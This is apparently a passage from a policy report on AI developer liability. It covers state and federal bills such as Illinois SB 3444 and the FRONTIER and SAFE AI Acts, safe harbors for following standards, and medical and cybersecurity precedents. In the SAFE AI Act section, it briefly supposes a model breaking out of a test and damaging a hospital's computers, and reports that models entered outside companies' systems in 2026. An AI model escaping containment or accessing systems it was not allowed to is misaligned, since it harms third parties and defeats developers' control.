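The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026.

Anthropic has begun to use "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which says the accord supports similar steps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants legislation that would require such evaluators, testing, and audits.

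Because the accord is voluntary, breaking it would probably not give an injured person a claim. It could still matter as evidence if it leads developers to adopt common practices, since a practice shared by several companies looks more like industry custom than one company's policy does. If the companies write those practices down themselves, plaintiffs can object to them as they do to other industry guidance. A text from a government body would look more independent.

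Following the accord is also unlikely to satisfy the state laws. All three let a developer comply through a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent, and Illinois requires that standard to include equally rigorous outside audits. A voluntary accord would have trouble qualifying as such a standard.

### A framework as evidence against its author

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have force in negligence cases. Their main example is NIST's suggestion that developers have a plan for halting unacceptably risky work. Citing a 2024 review, they say many frontier developers did not appear to have such a plan, and conclude that a company without one would be liable for any damage that follows.

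The conclusion goes too far, because a voluntary standard is only evidence of what care requires, and the plaintiff would still have to show that a plan would have prevented the injury. The gap at issue is also between NIST's advice and what companies do. A gap between a company's conduct and its own published promises would be more damaging, because the company could not say it had never accepted the rule.

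Anthropic has documented some gaps of that kind. Besides the late tests, it admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. If someone had been hurt, a plaintiff could have quoted the admission. Ramakrishnan fears that this sort of consequence will discourage companies from looking for problems.

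A framework that promised particular tests before release would help the plaintiffs who accuse OpenAI of cutting its safety testing short, because they could compare the promise with the company's schedule. But it would help only if it covered the kind of harm they are suing over. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complains that OpenAI's framework is limited to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A teenager's slow decline over months of conversation would probably not qualify.

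A hospital that lost patient records to an attack carried out with Astra would be in a stronger position. OpenAI announced that the model could break into well-protected systems, so it could hardly argue that it had not foreseen such an attack. The hospital's lawyers could then ask which safeguards were running at the time and how the company had decided they were enough.

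## Laws and bills that would turn conformity into protection for AI developers

Under the three state laws on frontier AI, a developer that publishes a safety framework mainly takes on duties. An Illinois bill would have shielded developers that published a similar document from lawsuits over the worst disasters their models might cause. Other state measures offer narrower protection, sometimes only against government penalties. In Congress, the leading bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force, and one would make developers liable for more of the harm their models cause.

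### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on the model's test results.

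A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model did something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. An attack that a hacker directed step by step using a model would fit neither description, so the developer would have had no protection from lawsuits by the victims. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations or more than $100 million of computing.

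For disasters that qualified, the bill would have barred claims based on ordinary negligence or strict liability. It would also have excused gross negligence that fell short of recklessness, whereas Ball's proposed safe harbor does not protect gross negligence.

Developers would have written the standard themselves. The protocol had to give a "high-level summary" of seven topics, such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. A developer had to state "whether and how" it used outside testers, so it could comply by stating that it used none. It could also redact trade secrets. The bill assigned no one to check whether a protocol was adequate.

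Some developers could have qualified with even less. A new model needed neither document if the developer didn't expect it to differ materially from a model it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's Code of Practice or to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The agreement with the agency had to provide for evaluations, but the models didn't have to do well in them. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework was also enough, so a developer that already obeyed California's SB 53 might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything more.

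Under the size threshold, if a developer's carelessness contributed to 99 deaths, every family could sue, but one more death could have barred all their claims. Ball's fallback option instead limits full protection to smaller incidents.

Enormous losses arguably warrant different treatment, because a developer may be unable to pay for or insure against them. American law on nuclear accidents does treat them differently, but it combines strict liability with insurance pools that the nuclear companies fund. Those pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to PPC Land (2026). SB 3444 had no such fund, so victims would have borne the loss themselves unless someone else was liable.

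### Who supported the Illinois shield, and what happened to it

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill. She warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said state laws could work if they moved toward a common federal system. Her argument supports uniform rules, but Illinois could have pursued uniformity by copying California's duties without adding immunity. An OpenAI spokesperson also said the bill focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

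Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That overstates the bill's reach, since it did not protect developers from liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The family in the chatbot case could have used SB 3261. SB 3444 would not have affected their claim, because the harm was too small for its liability shield to apply.

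Weil told Munis that SB 3444 offered "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who studies AI liability, objected that victims would have to prove a developer's state of mind. She said the law usually makes companies pay for harm from highly dangerous activities regardless of intent, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

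Lior is right about intent, but SB 3444 also withheld protection from reckless developers, and recklessness may be easier to prove. A plaintiff could look for test results showing that the company knew of a serious danger and released the model anyway. That would have given developers a reason to design tests that were unlikely to produce such results, and the bill would have let them write their own testing procedures.

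The bill's prospects were poor from the start. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of Illinois residents in its poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the question left out the bill's conditions, so the poll is better evidence of opinion on immunity in general than on this version. Cunningham himself wrote in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. OpenAI told Politico that it would work with Illinois on a framework with penalties like those in California and New York.

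SB 3444 did not receive a committee vote that spring. Its deadline passed after several extensions, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, its law on safety frameworks.

### Product liability bills that rely on "industry best practices"

Another group of 2026 bills would protect developers from suits over ordinary injuries, including the kind in the chatbot case. Fryc identifies SB 3502 and SB 3590 in Illinois, HB 712 in Maryland and H 792 in Vermont, all proposals when he wrote early that year.

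These bills offer something to both plaintiffs and developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Mary Edly-Allen as SB 3590, would allow claims against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings or instructions, and breach of an express warranty. A statute like this would make it harder for a company to argue that its chatbot is a service that product liability law doesn't cover. A business that deploys another company's system would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the product or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it contrary to the warranty.

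In exchange, developers could earn a safe harbor by testing, evaluating and auditing the system "consistent with industry best practices" and sending the state attorney general a data sheet. The sheet would describe the system's intended uses, training data and foreseeable risks, what the company had done about those risks, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

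This requires more than SB 3444 did, and more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show, because the developer has to test the particular system. The chatbot company would have to tell the attorney general whether it had foreseen that teenagers might confide suicidal thoughts, and what happened when testers did so. If the sheet left that out, the family could argue that the company did not qualify for the safe harbor.

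But the protection depends on what "industry best practices" means. Fryc notes that most bills of this kind do not specify who decides which outside standards qualify. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which already works on such practices, could end up writing the conditions of their own immunity. If courts took the phrase to mean whatever leading companies do, developers would be safe from suit even if the whole industry tested too little, which would reverse Judge Hand's rule in the tugboat case.

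A court could read the phrase more strictly, since the best practice in an industry may be much better than the usual one. But each side would then need experts to testify about which practices were best. Marchant wanted published standards partly to help juries avoid such disputes.

Companies that only deploy a system could qualify more easily, by adopting a risk management framework that draws on outside standards. If the chatbot company had rented its model from a larger developer, it would want the court to treat it as a deployer. The family would reply that turning a general model into a companion for teenagers was a substantial change, which would make the company liable as a developer.

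### Texas and Colorado: a defense against the state

The defense in Texas's law covers a different kind of case from these product liability bills, although Fryc describes them as following Texas. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, including developing or deploying a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, so injured people cannot sue under it.

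A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management guidance for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognized framework. NIST is a government agency, so companies have less of a role in writing its guidance than in writing "industry best practices". ISO/IEC 42001 could also count as a recognized framework. The company conducts the review itself, and the attorney general can dispute in court whether the company complied.

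The defense applies to the attorney general's enforcement suits, but not to claims for negligence, defective design or wrongful death. The family could therefore bring all of these claims in Texas, regardless of which framework the company had followed. The company might still tell the jury that the legislature thought well enough of NIST's framework to reward its use, but this would only be evidence.

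Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring, had a similar defense. It too applied only when the attorney general sued. To use it, a company had to discover and cure its violation and be following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework.

The act also required deployers to run a risk management program in line with one of those frameworks, so a deployer that met this duty would already have satisfied part of the defense. Fryc reports that the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's proposed revision of the act removed the references to outside standards. Without them, conformity would have had no special legal effect in the state's enforcement cases, though companies could still have offered it as evidence of care.

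Two other state proposals differ over who chooses the standard. Washington's HB 2157 would presume that a company complied with the statute if it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The EU has a similar presumption for harmonized standards, but the European Commission can reject an unsuitable standard, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001, and Washington's bill gives no regulator that power. New York's S 1169 would let the state attorney general designate standards besides NIST's, so the attorney general could refuse to recognize an industry-written standard that was too lenient.

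California's SB 813, which only makes an audit relevant evidence, gives developers less than any of these measures.

### Congress and the states

Congress could give developers stronger protection because it can override state law. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, which would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and evaluated their models. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine such a shield with disclosure requirements.

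By 2026, the debate had shifted from immunity to preemption. In March, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws and said states should not regulate AI development. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

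Trahan published a revised version in November without Obernolte's formal support. Between the two versions, Anthropic circulated its own draft, and three House members then produced the SAFE AI Act. The table compares the four texts.

| | Who sets the safety rules | Who checks | Effect on state AI laws | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers, within federal minimums | Independent auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Preserves generally applicable law |
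| Anthropic's draft, October | Developers; the regulator can't define a "safe" model | Evaluators that certify themselves | Overrides state frontier laws; keeps child-safety and other laws | Stops courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Trahan proposes liability changes in a separate bill |
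| SAFE AI Act, December | The federal government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

### What the first FRONTIER Act would have overridden

The July bill would have required large developers to write and publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. A new official in the Commerce Department would have set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The biggest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have needed a licensed verification organization to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

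The bill defined adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is closer to the FDA's judgment on a heart valve than to a process certificate. But the bill gave a favorable assessment no special effect in a lawsuit, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

States could not have imposed new requirements on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. The summary listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the proposal targeted. The proposal would have preserved generally applicable laws, laws that protect minors, and rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, so the teenager's family could still have sued under ordinary tort law.

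A lawsuit over a catastrophe might have been less straightforward, because the Supreme Court in *Riegel* treated the duties that juries enforce as state "requirements". If victims had argued that a developer was negligent for not hiring a better auditor, the developer could have replied that the state was imposing an audit obligation that the federal law prohibited. The clause protecting generally applicable laws would have given the victims a good answer, because negligence law applies to everyone. Congress could have avoided the dispute by stating that the bill did not affect claims for damages.

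A developer that broke the rules on transparency, reporting or verification would have owed up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and any state attorneys general who chose to take part could have enforced these rules. The Secretary of Commerce could have suspended or restricted a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that defied such an order would have owed up to $10 million per violation per day. A victim might also have tried to use a violation to prove negligence, but only for the kind of harm the act was meant to prevent.

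### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, 2026. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found that the draft handled most state laws much as the July FRONTIER Act did. The draft's main addition would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Outside evaluators would have assessed developers, and developers could have paid them as long as the evaluators stayed independent. Evaluators would have had to register with the Commerce Department, but they could have certified their own qualifications, and the department could not have set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to sell the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

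TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft under which the Commerce Department could have stopped a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model threatened at least $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. No other federal agency could have suspended a model. The judge would not have deferred to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

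Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious administration, and a court hearing would give developers some protection from officials who wanted to punish them. But that concern does not explain why the regulator should be unable to set standards for evaluators.

SB 3444, the Illinois bill that Anthropic had opposed in April, would have taken away victims' compensation after a disaster. Anthropic's draft, as Hashim and TechSpot describe it, did not give developers immunity from damages, so people who had already been injured would mostly have kept their claims. But it could have prevented a court from ordering a dangerous model off the market before a disaster happened, and people trying to prevent an injury would have had to rely on the Commerce Department instead.

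After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Federal bills that leave state law in place

In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set safety standards, and to let states add their own. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December, all three leading frontier AI bills had adopted the request about states. None would preempt stronger state laws, and all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

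The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It would set no binding federal safety standards and would leave assessments to independent verifiers. Trahan addresses lawsuits in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She and her Democratic colleagues Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules" and called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Under the proposal, the government would write the safety standards, and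 its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a model breaks out of a test and damages a hospital's computers, much as several models entered outside companies' systems in 2026. The hospital could sue the developer even though nobody had told the model to attack. The rule's effect would depend largely on whether the developer could defend itself by proving that it had met the federal standards. Without that defense, the rule would work much like the strict liability that Weil favors, and conformity would help mainly against punitive damages.

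The family in the chatbot case would probably gain little from this provision, because their son was a user of the product and not a third party. They would still depend on state law, which the bill leaves in place.

As of early December, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the third of the leading bills, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

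If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, developers would probably cite *Riegel* and argue that an approved AI model deserves the same protection as the approved catheter in that case. The comparison would be weak because the medical device statute expressly bars additional state requirements, while the MONITOR Act allows stronger state laws. *Geier*, the airbag case, might help them more, but only if regulators had deliberately given developers a choice that a verdict for the victim would take away.

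## Whether legal protection makes firms safer

Most of these bills depend on a prediction about how developers would respond to legal protection. Marchant expects it to give firms a reason to meet standards they now ignore, while critics expect firms to do no more than the standard requires. Either could be right, depending on the courts and the standard.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI system has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm, and a precaution costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth its cost to society. But the developer compares that cost with the damages it expects to avoid paying.

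If courts impose liability in 80 percent of cases, the precaution saves the developer $8 million a year in liability, which is more than it costs, so the developer takes it. If that rate falls to 40 percent, perhaps because victims struggle to prove what went wrong, the precaution saves only $4 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it.

Suppose a legislature fully protects any developer that meets a certain standard. The table shows what the developer does and the yearly risk that remains.

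| | Courts impose liability in 80% of cases | Courts impose liability in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Takes the precaution; 1% risk | Skips it; 2% risk |
| Full shield for a standard that requires the precaution | Takes it; 1% risk | Takes it; 1% risk |
| Full shield for a $1 million standard that omits it | Drops it; 2% risk | Skips it; 2% risk |

Meeting the weak standard costs $1 million and fully protects the developer from liability, so the developer has no financial reason to spend another $5 million. Victims get nothing from the developer under either standard, although there are fewer victims under the strong one.

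In this example, legal protection improves safety only when courts are unreliable and the standard contains the right precaution. When courts are reliable, even a good standard adds no safety, and victims lose their compensation.

Partial protection can encourage a precaution while doing less damage than full protection when the standard is poor. Suppose meeting the strong standard lowers the chance of liability from 40 to 25 percent. Without the precaution, the developer expects to pay $8 million a year in damages. With it, the developer expects to pay $2.5 million in damages and $5 million for the precaution, so conforming is slightly cheaper. If the weak standard lowers the chance of liability only from 80 to 60 percent, the precaution still saves $6 million, so the developer keeps the precaution.

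All this assumes the developer can pay the full $1 billion. If it had only $500 million to lose, the precaution would save it $4 million even with the more reliable courts, so it would skip the precaution.

### Maine's guidelines for doctors

Several states tried this kind of protection for doctors in the 1990s. Maine's program, which took effect in 1992, covered obstetrics and gynecology, anesthesiology, radiology and emergency medicine. A participating doctor who had followed an approved guideline could use that as an affirmative defense to a malpractice claim. One guideline described when an emergency doctor could skip neck X-rays after a car accident. Doctors often ordered these X-rays for fear of a lawsuit.

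A committee made up mostly of doctors chose the guidelines, largely from those of national medical associations, and the state licensing board adopted them as regulations. Patients could not use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence unless the doctor brought up the guideline first.

Between 58 and 90 percent of doctors joined the program, depending on the specialty, according to *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016), a report for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. But the guidelines covered only an estimated 3 to 4 percent of medical practice in the state. After five years, there was one reported claim in which a doctor had used the defense.

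A federal health agency evaluated the program's effect on obstetric care by comparing Maine during the program with Maine in the five years before it, and with Vermont and New Hampshire. Participating doctors performed fewer cesarean sections than before, but the comparison groups showed similar or larger declines. However, participants improved more than other doctors at following the guideline on fetal distress. The agency did not measure whether mothers or babies were healthier as a result. Only one doctor in five reported changing anything because of the program, and many said they had already been following the guidelines.

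The improvement on fetal distress may partly reflect better paperwork, because the evaluators relied on medical records and participating doctors documented their compliance more fully. The comparison with Vermont could also have hidden some of the program's effect, because Vermont passed its own safe harbor for doctors in 1992.

Maine's major insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems, so the GAO, Congress's audit agency, could not tell whether the state's program had reduced unnecessary tests (*Maine Practice Guidelines*, 1995).

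Florida ran a similar four-year program limited to cesarean sections, and only 20 percent of obstetricians joined. This raises a minor concern about Marchant's argument, since legal protection may attract few people if it covers little of their work.

### What Oregon's malpractice claims show

In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 to estimate the effect of such a safe harbor, which the state did not have. They found that it would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in only 1 percent of the claims.

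The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Medical Malpractice & Guideline Use* (2015) reports that a guideline applied in 133 of the malpractice claims, and that the doctor had followed it in 68 of those. In six of the 68, following the guideline may have contributed to the injury.

According to KevinMD (2014), a medical website, the safe harbor would have helped the doctor in three claims. In another 14, the patient might have won by showing that the doctor had departed from a guideline. In 41 claims, the largest group, the patient might have avoided harm if the doctor had followed the guideline. Mello and Kachalia give smaller percentages for these results, apparently because they count from a larger sample of 907 claims.

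They offer two reasons why the safe harbor would have made so little difference in court: guidelines applied to only about 15 percent of the larger sample, and doctors who had followed one tended to win anyway. Courts in every state already let experts discuss such guidelines. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, complying with them, "while not conclusive, may be sufficient" to support a finding of proper care, as *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* explains.

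The 41 claims are the study's best evidence for a safe harbor, but they show only that following good guidelines could prevent injuries. The study could not show whether legal protection would get more doctors to follow them. The guidelines were already available, and doctors had departed from them in about half of the cases where they applied.

Medical associations might also weaken their guidelines if they knew compliance would protect their members in court. Mello and Kachalia mention this predicted danger, but the state programs were too small and too poorly evaluated to test it.

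The review found much more research on another way of reducing doctors' liability, caps on damages for pain and suffering. The caps lowered the number of claims, the average payment and some kinds of unnecessary treatment. The evidence on quality of care was too mixed for a conclusion, so even after extensive study of a large and simple change in liability, it remains unclear whether patients became safer or less safe.

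### Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbor and its successors

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison for AI because its standards are more like AI's. Since November 2018, Ohio has given companies an affirmative defense to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company must follow a written security program that "reasonably" conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family of information security management standards.

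How extensive a company's security program must be depends partly on the company's size, its resources and the cost of security tools. When a framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version. The statute does not require an outside audit, so a company doesn't have to prove that it conformed until someone sues.

Other states protect companies in different ways. Most of the table comes from *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a survey of nine states by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

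| State | What the company must do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio and Iowa | Follow a written program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework | An affirmative defense to tort claims over a data breach |
| Utah | Much the same | A broader defense, which can cover how the company responded to the breach |
| Connecticut | Follow a program that conforms to a recognized framework | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent or worse |
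| Texas | The same, for companies with fewer than 250 employees | No punitive damages |
| Nevada | Follow the payment card industry's standard or, if it takes no cards, encrypt certain data | No liability for damages, unless it was grossly negligent or worse |
| Oklahoma | Use "reasonable safeguards" and notify people of breaches | No civil penalties, and an affirmative defense under the state's breach law |
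| Nebraska and Tennessee | Avoid gross negligence or worse | No liability in class actions |

Some of these laws can do little to get companies to adopt standards. Nebraska and Tennessee protect a company whether or not it follows one. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that Utah also protects companies that follow their own reasonable security framework. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that followed a safety framework it wrote itself, if a court found the framework reasonable.

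The main objection to these laws is that they encourage companies to do too little, as in the weak-standard case in the invented example. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse warned in *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* that the law would encourage a race to the bottom. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because it would encourage companies to do "the minimum", according to Radey Law (2024).

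A later Florida bill, the House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 1183* (2025), would have given companies a presumption against liability in class actions and let them use an internal assessment to prove their compliance. It would also have applied to class actions filed before it took effect. There may be other reasons to protect those defendants, but a new law can't change the precautions they took or skipped years earlier.

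### What nobody seems to have measured

There appears to be no published study of whether Ohio's law led more companies to adopt security frameworks, or whether the companies that adopted them had fewer breaches. Nevada's protection dates from 2010, so recency alone does not explain the lack of evidence.

Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023), in *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity*, surveyed organizations in Indiana about their security practices. This survey alone can't show the effect of Ohio's law, but similar surveys done before and after a state created a safe harbor could help show whether the law changed those practices.

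Laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches provide indirect evidence. Some states waived this duty when the lost data was encrypted, and companies invested more in encryption in those states. This suggests that firms respond when the law rewards one clearly defined precaution. But research on notification laws more generally found no drop in the number or size of breaches, so a change in what companies buy or write down may not make people safer.

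The effect of Ohio's law on security would be hard to measure. Many companies operate in several states, so a firm might adopt a framework everywhere because of Ohio's law, or adopt it in Ohio because a customer elsewhere demanded it. Companies that choose to conform may also have been more careful from the start. And a company with better monitoring may discover more breaches, so a simple count would make its security look worse.

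### How far this carries over to AI

A legal shield for AI developers could matter in court more often than the medical results suggest. Maine's guidelines addressed particular decisions, such as whether to order an X-ray, so they seldom matched the facts of a lawsuit. Cybersecurity frameworks cover a company's whole security program, which makes the defense relevant to almost any breach. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI guidance are similarly broad. A statute that gave full protection for following them could block many more claims than Maine's program did, even though compliance would show little about which precautions the developer took.

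In the chatbot case, a rule like Maine's would help the company only if an approved guideline covered conversations with suicidal teenagers and the company had followed it. A rule like Ohio's might protect the company because it had a sound general program, even if nobody there had considered the danger.

People also have less experience with AI standards than with medical guidelines or established security controls, so a legislature is less able to tell whether it is protecting firms for taking the $5 million precaution or for completing the $1 million paperwork.

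The law's effects are hard to measure because accidents are rare. Suppose twelve frontier developers each faced the 2 percent yearly risk from the invented example. Over ten years, the expected total would be 2.4 accidents, or 1.2 if a new law halved the risk. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small, even if researchers knew about every accident.

Comparing states would not help much either. A doctor in Maine mostly treats patients in Maine, but an AI developer usually releases the same model across the country. A shield in Illinois could change how the developer tests that model, which would affect customers in every other state and leave researchers without an unaffected group for comparison.

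Researchers could instead measure precautions directly, such as how long developers test a model, how often they bring in outsiders and whether they delay a release after finding a problem. They would need to collect this information before a law changed. Incident reports alone could mislead them. If Ramakrishnan is right that fear of liability discourages investigation, legal protection might increase the number of reported problems because developers would look harder for them.

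No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how liability changes the precautions AI developers take. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) comes closest, but it concerns legal rules for using data, not accidents. It describes a trade-off like the one in the invented example. If a safe harbor is too narrow or too costly to qualify for, companies will not change what they do, and if it is too broad, they lose much of their reason to prevent harm. Nobody has measured where either limit lies for AI developers.

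## Safeguards against standards that serve only as a defense

A legislature that offers developers legal protection is partly guessing, because it lacks measurements of how they respond to it. It can limit the harm from a wrong guess by controlling who writes the standard, what the standard requires, how much protection compliance provides, and who checks that the developer complied. Most of these safeguards already exist somewhere, though seldom together.

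### Authorship

Balanced voting is meant to stop one interest from passing a standard over everyone else's objections. IEEE's one-third cap on each interest category might not have stopped the steel companies in *Allied Tube*, because voters choose their own category, and a sales director's wife could have registered as a member of the general public. Sorting voters by who paid their fees and travel would work better. But a few people write the text, and a cap on votes doesn't limit how many of them come from one interest. Extending the cap to this drafting group would help, although on a specialized subject there may not be enough qualified people outside the companies to fill the other seats.

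Funded seats address that shortage. Besides its grants to consumer and union groups, the European Commission gives the environmental coalition ECOS an average of €833,000 a year and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. On JTC 21, the European AI committee, Small Business Standards now leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the work. The Commission acknowledges that all these groups still struggle because the process is long and costly, and the grants don't come with a vote.

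A public register of every expert's employer, and of each consultant's clients, would show when a consultant who appears independent is working for a company. IEEE already requires participants to disclose their employers. Engineers may speak less frankly if outsiders can trace a remark to a company, which is a reason to keep some minutes private, but a membership list doesn't reveal who said what. A register would also help judges who want to examine a committee before trusting its standard, as the judge in *Bhoodai* did.

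A government can also decide which standards count. New York's S 1169 would let the state attorney general choose some of them, but the bill itself also accepts NIST's AI framework, according to Fryc. That framework lets each organization set its own risk tolerance, so a company that disliked a demanding standard on the attorney general's list could use NIST's framework instead.

The European Commission can give a harmonized standard legal effect, and it can restrict or withdraw that effect if Parliament or a member state formally objects. But officials need technical knowledge to judge any standard, and governments turned to private standards because they lacked that knowledge. The Commission had about a dozen officials to review the draft AI standards, and a state attorney general may have no comparable staff.

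### Access

People can't criticize a standard they haven't read. A fee of a couple of hundred dollars for a copy matters little in a large lawsuit, but it may deter a parent or journalist who would have noticed a gap before anyone was hurt.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in its 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* ruling. The Commission can normally withhold a document if releasing it would harm someone's commercial interests, but the court held that the public's interest in free access to the law outweighed those interests for the harmonized standards at issue.

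The European Commission says the ruling doesn't extend to drafts. It argues that releasing drafts, minutes or experts' contributions would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Outsiders can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, though they may have to buy it first. The ruling therefore helps people read a standard that binds them more than it helps them influence what a standard says.

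Free publication could also make the authorship problem worse. A standards body that loses income from sales has to replace it, and the companies on its committees are an obvious source. A government could avoid this by paying for public access to any standard it gives legal effect. An American legislature could also grant protection only for standards that anyone can read for free, which would give companies that want it a reason to support free publication.

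### Measurable outcomes

A standard that limits how often a product fails is harder to satisfy with paperwork than one that requires a risk-management process. For the companion chatbot, such a standard might cap the rate of dangerous replies in simulated conversations with suicidal teenagers.

The European Commission already uses a checklist that helps keep harmonized standards from serving only as a defense. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. Tests should be reproducible. Officials applied these criteria in the February 2025 review that found problems with the draft AI standards.

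Showing that a failure rate is low takes a lot of testing. If a standard sets a limit of one dangerous reply in 1,000 conversations, a chatbot that fails exactly that often has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 independent test conversations without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company would therefore need about 3,000 conversations without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that its product was below the limit. For a limit of one in a million, it would need about three million.

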